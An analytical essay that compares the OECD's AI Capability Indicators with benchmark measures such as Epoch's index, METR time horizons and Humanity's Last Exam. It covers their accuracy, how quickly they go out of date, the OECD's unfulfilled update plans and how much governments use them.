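The OECD's scales cover the widest range of human abilities. Epoch's index relies mainly on written tests and computer tasks, and METR's best-known results are for software. METR has also estimated time horizons for other kinds of work, and Hobbs and colleagues say AI is improving at tasks such as interpreting video and handling objects in simulation. But there are no comparable measurements for calming a frightened patient or dressing someone who can't stand. The AI Index covers many fields, but it can only report results from tests that exist.

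The OECD describes what AI would have to do at each level even where no test exists, which is particularly useful for thinking about uneven progress. Hobbs and colleagues imagined four futures for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and gave AI a level on each of the nine scales in each future. They also imagined variants, such as a "Forgetful AI" and a "Digital Only AI". A government could plan differently for AI that does most office work but can't handle physical objects than for AI that does both. A single capability index can't distinguish these two cases. Their working paper also illustrates the four futures with time horizons, so the OECD's foresight team found a use for both kinds of measure.

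A single level for each domain can still hide differences that matter to a government. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI is much worse at reasoning in languages with little written material. The OECD's language scale considers how many languages a system supports, but the published rating is a single number, 3. An Icelandic ministry planning an AI helpline would learn more from a modest benchmark in Icelandic than from that rating.

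### Are they accurate and repeatable?

Benchmark results are much easier to repeat than expert ratings. Two laboratories that give the same model the same questions under the same conditions should get nearly the same score. The OECD's raters disagreed widely about numeracy, and the OECD described its 2025 rating rule in two ways that could lead to different levels.

Different benchmark measures also tend to rank models in a similar order. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with six other measures, including Epoch's index, across 20 models. The rank correlations were between 0.75 and 0.97, but one of the six measures was just the model's release date. Newer models are better at most things, so almost any two measures will agree about a group that includes old and new ones. This agreement doesn't show that the measures are a good guide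 to the difference between two current models.

Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't show that they predict how AI will do at real work. Burden, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2024 that people evaluate AI to predict how it will perform later, just as universities look at exam results to predict success in a degree. In his view, a benchmark score predicts little about questions outside the benchmark. If two systems score 80% and 50%, the first is probably better, but both might be poor if the questions were easy.

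Burden's main example is HELM, the general set of benchmarks that Jiang Chen used for comparison. Burden considers it one of the better ones, yet its only test of "sentiment analysis" (judging whether a text is positive or negative) uses film reviews in English. He imagines a system that can't judge sentiment, but identifies the film, looks up its average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high. It might do quite well on the original reviews but would be useless for sorting complaints to a hospital. HELM's makers reduced this risk by adding reviews with small changes that reverse their meaning, but all the reviews were still about films.

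Burden also blames leaderboards, which reward developers for raising the score whether or not the underlying ability improves. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who invented "chmess", a game that differs from chess in only a few rules. In Burden's view, AI developers build systems that are excellent at chmess and then claim that the systems are good at chess.

More recent assessments support him. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a July 2026 OECD guest post, Lee Tiedrich cites the latest International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepared. The report found that evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, either because test results are inflated or because the tests differ too much from actual use.

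None of this supports expert ratings, because Burden wants better measurement and says explicitly that he doesn't want to give up on numbers. He also criticises B-suite, an earlier attempt to measure capabilities, which labelled tasks with the capabilities they required and added up the results. The resulting scores couldn't predict how a system would do on a new task. The same objection applies to the OECD's levels, because the OECD describes no check on whether a system at level 3 succeeds at new level 3 tasks and fails at new level 4 ones. ADeLe's developers did test their demand ratings on unfamiliar questions. Burden's critique therefore supports ADeLe more than the OECD's scales, which he wrote too early to discuss.

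### How the ratings look two years later

AI has changed so much since November 2024 that some of the OECD's ratings are now misleading, but certain ratings have become outdated faster than others.

For problem solving, the OECD rated planning programs at level 2, which is for systems that deal with "complex professional problems framed using conventional domain abstractions". It considered language models too unreliable for level 3. Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and at the world finals of a programming contest for university teams.

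These results don't establish that AI has reached level 3. Mathematics is a clear example of "conventional domain abstractions", so going by the wording alone, a system could solve every famous problem in the subject and still be at level 2. Level 3 also involves problems that people describe in everyday language. The benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations is more relevant because it covers ordinary professional work, but its tasks were precisely specified. The OECD objected that language models were unreliable, and Hobbs and colleagues still considered this a substantial problem. Even so, models have improved so much since 2024 that a new panel would probably put problem solving at level 3 or higher.

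On the metacognition and critical thinking scale, systems at level 2 "work with familiar information that may contain ambiguities". To reach level 3, they must integrate unfamiliar information and evaluate their own knowledge. The Government Office for Science notes that newer models can work through a chain of reasoning before they act, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake and change their approach.

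Hobbs and colleagues still listed metacognition among the areas in which people outperform AI. But they cited the OECD's indicators for this, so it is hardly independent evidence. A system can also fall short of people and still be at level 3 or 4, because only level 5 means matching them. The evidence doesn't settle whether the rating should change, and settling it would take questions with known demand levels.

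The OECD rated robotic intelligence at level 2, for robots in "partially known, mostly static, semi-structured environments". Level 3 would require reliable multi-step work and collaboration with people. Google DeepMind (November 2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. This is impressive, but a production line is a semi-structured environment, and at that rate the robot would drop or misplace 40 parts in every thousand. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Using a language model this way is an advance, but it is well short of reliable.

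Driverless cars are a harder case. City streets are not "mostly static", and Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). The same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. If driverless cars count as robots, they seem to exceed level 2 in ordinary traffic but fail when something unusual happens. They also do only one job. On balance, a 2 for robotic intelligence is still defensible.

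The manipulation rating has held up for similar reasons. Level 2 covers "controlled environments with low to moderate clutter", which describes most factories.

A reader therefore can't correct the old ratings by adding one level to each. The OECD gave problem solving and robotic intelligence the same level in 2024, and the gap between them has probably grown since. This affects anyone who uses the ratings to compare office work with manual work, including users of the OECD's exposure measure.

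### Benchmarks go out of date too

The OECD argues for human reference points partly on the ground that rapid AI progress can quickly overtake a benchmark. For example, in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), Phan and colleagues introduced a test meant to be an extremely hard measure of knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines. The best score on the full set was then 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the newer model could use tools, but the test clearly has much less room left to measure improvement.

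Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) now has a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, released by its makers. Claude Opus 5.5 has already scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

Epoch's index is less vulnerable to this because researchers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. Extending METR's time horizons is more expensive. To measure a model with a time horizon of several weeks, METR needs tasks that take skilled people several weeks, and it needs to know how long those people took. METR also revises its method, which can change forecasts that use its results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its central estimate for AI that could replace human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it had switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons.

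The OECD's scales should last longer than any of these benchmarks. People will still be able to dress someone or win a political argument in 2036, so the top of the scale won't move much. The ratings do go out of date, however, and this is hard to notice because a rating of 2 looks the same whether experts chose it last week or two years ago. With a benchmark, a score of 98% shows that the test has become too easy.

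### What happened to the promised updates

The OECD knew that the ratings would age, and in 2025 it announced several ways to keep them current.

| Plan | When the OECD expected it | State of the plan in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First regular update of the ratings | Beginning of 2026 | No sign of new ratings |
| Monthly survey of an expert panel | Recruitment in 2025, launch in 2026 | No public trace of the panel or its surveys |
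| Repository of AI benchmarks | Launch with the beta release | Online, and open to contributions in May 2026 |
| Workshop on new tests | 2026, with development to follow in 2027 | No trace in the news |

The last row is weak evidence that the OECD dropped the idea, because a small workshop could easily take place without publicity. A new set of ratings or a monthly survey would be hard to miss, since its purpose would be to inform the public. The OECD's project page listed neither in June 2026.

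Only the repository clearly exists. The OECD describes it as a future collection of validated tests, sorted by the nine scales and their five levels, and invites researchers to submit tests. If they contribute enough, updates could take much less work, since the experts would no longer have to search for the evidence. Submissions still need review, though, and a large collection of language benchmarks won't help with the upper levels of manipulation, where there are hardly any benchmarks.

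The missing update matters most for the models that have changed people's view of AI. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD promised that its next edition would rate reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and the AI agents that companies released in 2025. By late 2026 all of these systems were old, and the OECD had not published a rating for any of them.

In the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was online by February 2026, the team said its two priorities for the year were keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to jobs. As part of the work on jobs, it presented a database of occupations at a conference on 1 April, according to the OECD's *AI's Implications for work* (2026), and published its exposure measure in May. The project page lists nine staff, two of them assistants, so it would be understandable if this work delayed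 updates to the indicators.

### Who decides which skills count?

Better ratings wouldn't satisfy every critic. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, objected to the OECD's role itself. In *PISA for Machine Learners*, a 2021 blog post republished by the National Education Policy Center, he argued that the project would establish the OECD as the authority on which skills schools should teach. In his view, the OECD would derive those skills from psychology, computer science and labour-market analysis, and might push aside other ideas of what education is for. Students would be valued for how well they complement machines, a quality he called "human-computer interaction capital".

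Williamson also thought the OECD assumed too readily that workers and AI would work together productively. It said little about the power AI companies have over the people who have to work with AI, or about employers who automate simply to cut costs. He warned that a "PISA for AI" might test what AI can do without holding it accountable for decisions that harm people.

He was writing about the project's first volume, more than three years before the scales appeared. The OECD's later reports contain a partial answer, although they don't mention him. The OECD says that the indicators "do not prescribe value-based decisions" and only show which changes to education are technically feasible. Elsewhere it accepts that people may need to keep some abilities that AI also has, for practical, cognitive or intrinsic reasons. A ministry could learn that AI writes better essays than most adults and still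 decide that every child should write essays, because writing teaches children to think.

This is a good reply to the fear that ratings will dictate what schools teach, but it is less convincing about what the OECD chooses to measure. The OECD says its framework covers the full range of human abilities used in the job market. It has no scale for taking part in public life, for example, which has little to do with employment, and ministries tend to pay attention to whatever has an international indicator.

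Switching to benchmarks wouldn't solve this problem. METR chose software tasks, and AI researchers write most benchmarks, picking problems that interest their field. Neither has any responsibility to schools. The OECD at least answers to governments, and it asked psychologists and education specialists to review its scales.

### Have governments used them?

Several public bodies have described the scales, but there is little sign that any government has based a decision on a rating.

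The most prominent mention of the indicators is in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report for a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. Karamanli, a French parliamentarian, describes them as a monitoring system that governments can use to compare AI with core human abilities, and notes that they are still in beta. But the committee's draft resolution, adopted on 8 September 2026, makes dozens of recommendations on jobs, training and workers' rights without referring to any of the indicators' levels. The committee instead asks the OECD for other tools, including regional indicators and a scorecard showing whether employers involve workers when they introduce AI.

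The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*, on an EU website, explains the indicators' five levels, and the MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, carries much the same text on its skills site. This publicity may lead to later use of the indicators. The OECD also circulated its call for evidence through an EU forum and was still looking for partners to test the link between capabilities and jobs.

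The scales have had more influence within the OECD. Hobbs and colleagues based their four scenarios for AI's future on them, with comments from delegations including those of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. They started from the ratings of late 2024, though the rest of their evidence ran to October 2025. In one scenario, AI plateaus at roughly the level it had reached by then. The growth in METR's time horizons up to February 2026 suggests that AI has kept improving since.

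The evidence of government use is clearer for METR's time horizons. The Government Office for Science cites them in its 2026 scenarios to show how far AI has advanced, and says that departments across the British government used its previous scenarios to test their policies. It also defines its three possible paths for AI by comparison with people: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all. This supports the OECD's view that policymakers want a comparison with people, although the comparison needn't come from a five-level scale.

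### Which questions can each measure answer?

The choice depends on what a government wants to know.

| Policy question | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI progress speeding up? | Epoch's index and METR's time horizons | Both mostly cover work on computers |
| How good is AI at a particular subject? | Individual benchmarks, as in the AI Index | The questions may differ from real work |
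| What can people do that AI still can't? | The OECD's level descriptions | The 2024 ratings need replacing |
| Which jobs should retraining programmes look at first? | The OECD's nine separate gaps for each occupation | They don't show what employers will do |
| Can this system do this job in our office? | A trial on the office's own cases | It takes time, and the result may not apply elsewhere |

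Benchmarks suit the first question because it concerns change. Even Burden accepts that they are useful for tracking the best models over time and comparing them with each other. A set of levels is too coarse for this, since AI could improve for years within level 2 without its rating changing. An annual update would also be too slow to show whether progress had sped up since the spring.

The OECD's descriptions are useful for the question about human strengths even without current ratings. A curriculum adviser could read the five levels for social interaction, try a recent chatbot and form a reasonable opinion about what it still lacks. That opinion would be less authoritative than an expert panel's, but it would concern a system that people are using. For language and reasoning, the adviser could also look up recent benchmark results. For manipulation, reports from factories and hospitals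 may be the best evidence available.

No general measure can replace a trial. Suppose a tax office wants AI to answer letters from the public. A Level 3 rating for language and a high place on Epoch's index are both reasons to think a trial is worthwhile, but they don't show how often the model will get the country's tax rules wrong or whether staff will notice when it does. Testing the model on a few hundred old letters with known correct answers would give a much better estimate of its error rate, especially if the office included difficult letters and counted serious mistakes separately.

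Safety questions need different evidence, because capability only partly determines whether an AI system would help a criminal or act against its instructions. Burden points out that most people could do serious harm but very few do, so evaluators should look for the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guest post from 4 December 2026, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé add that behaviour in controlled tests doesn't always predict behaviour after release. For governments that can't wait for better predictions, they describe ways to make society less vulnerable to failures and limit how far the harm can spread.
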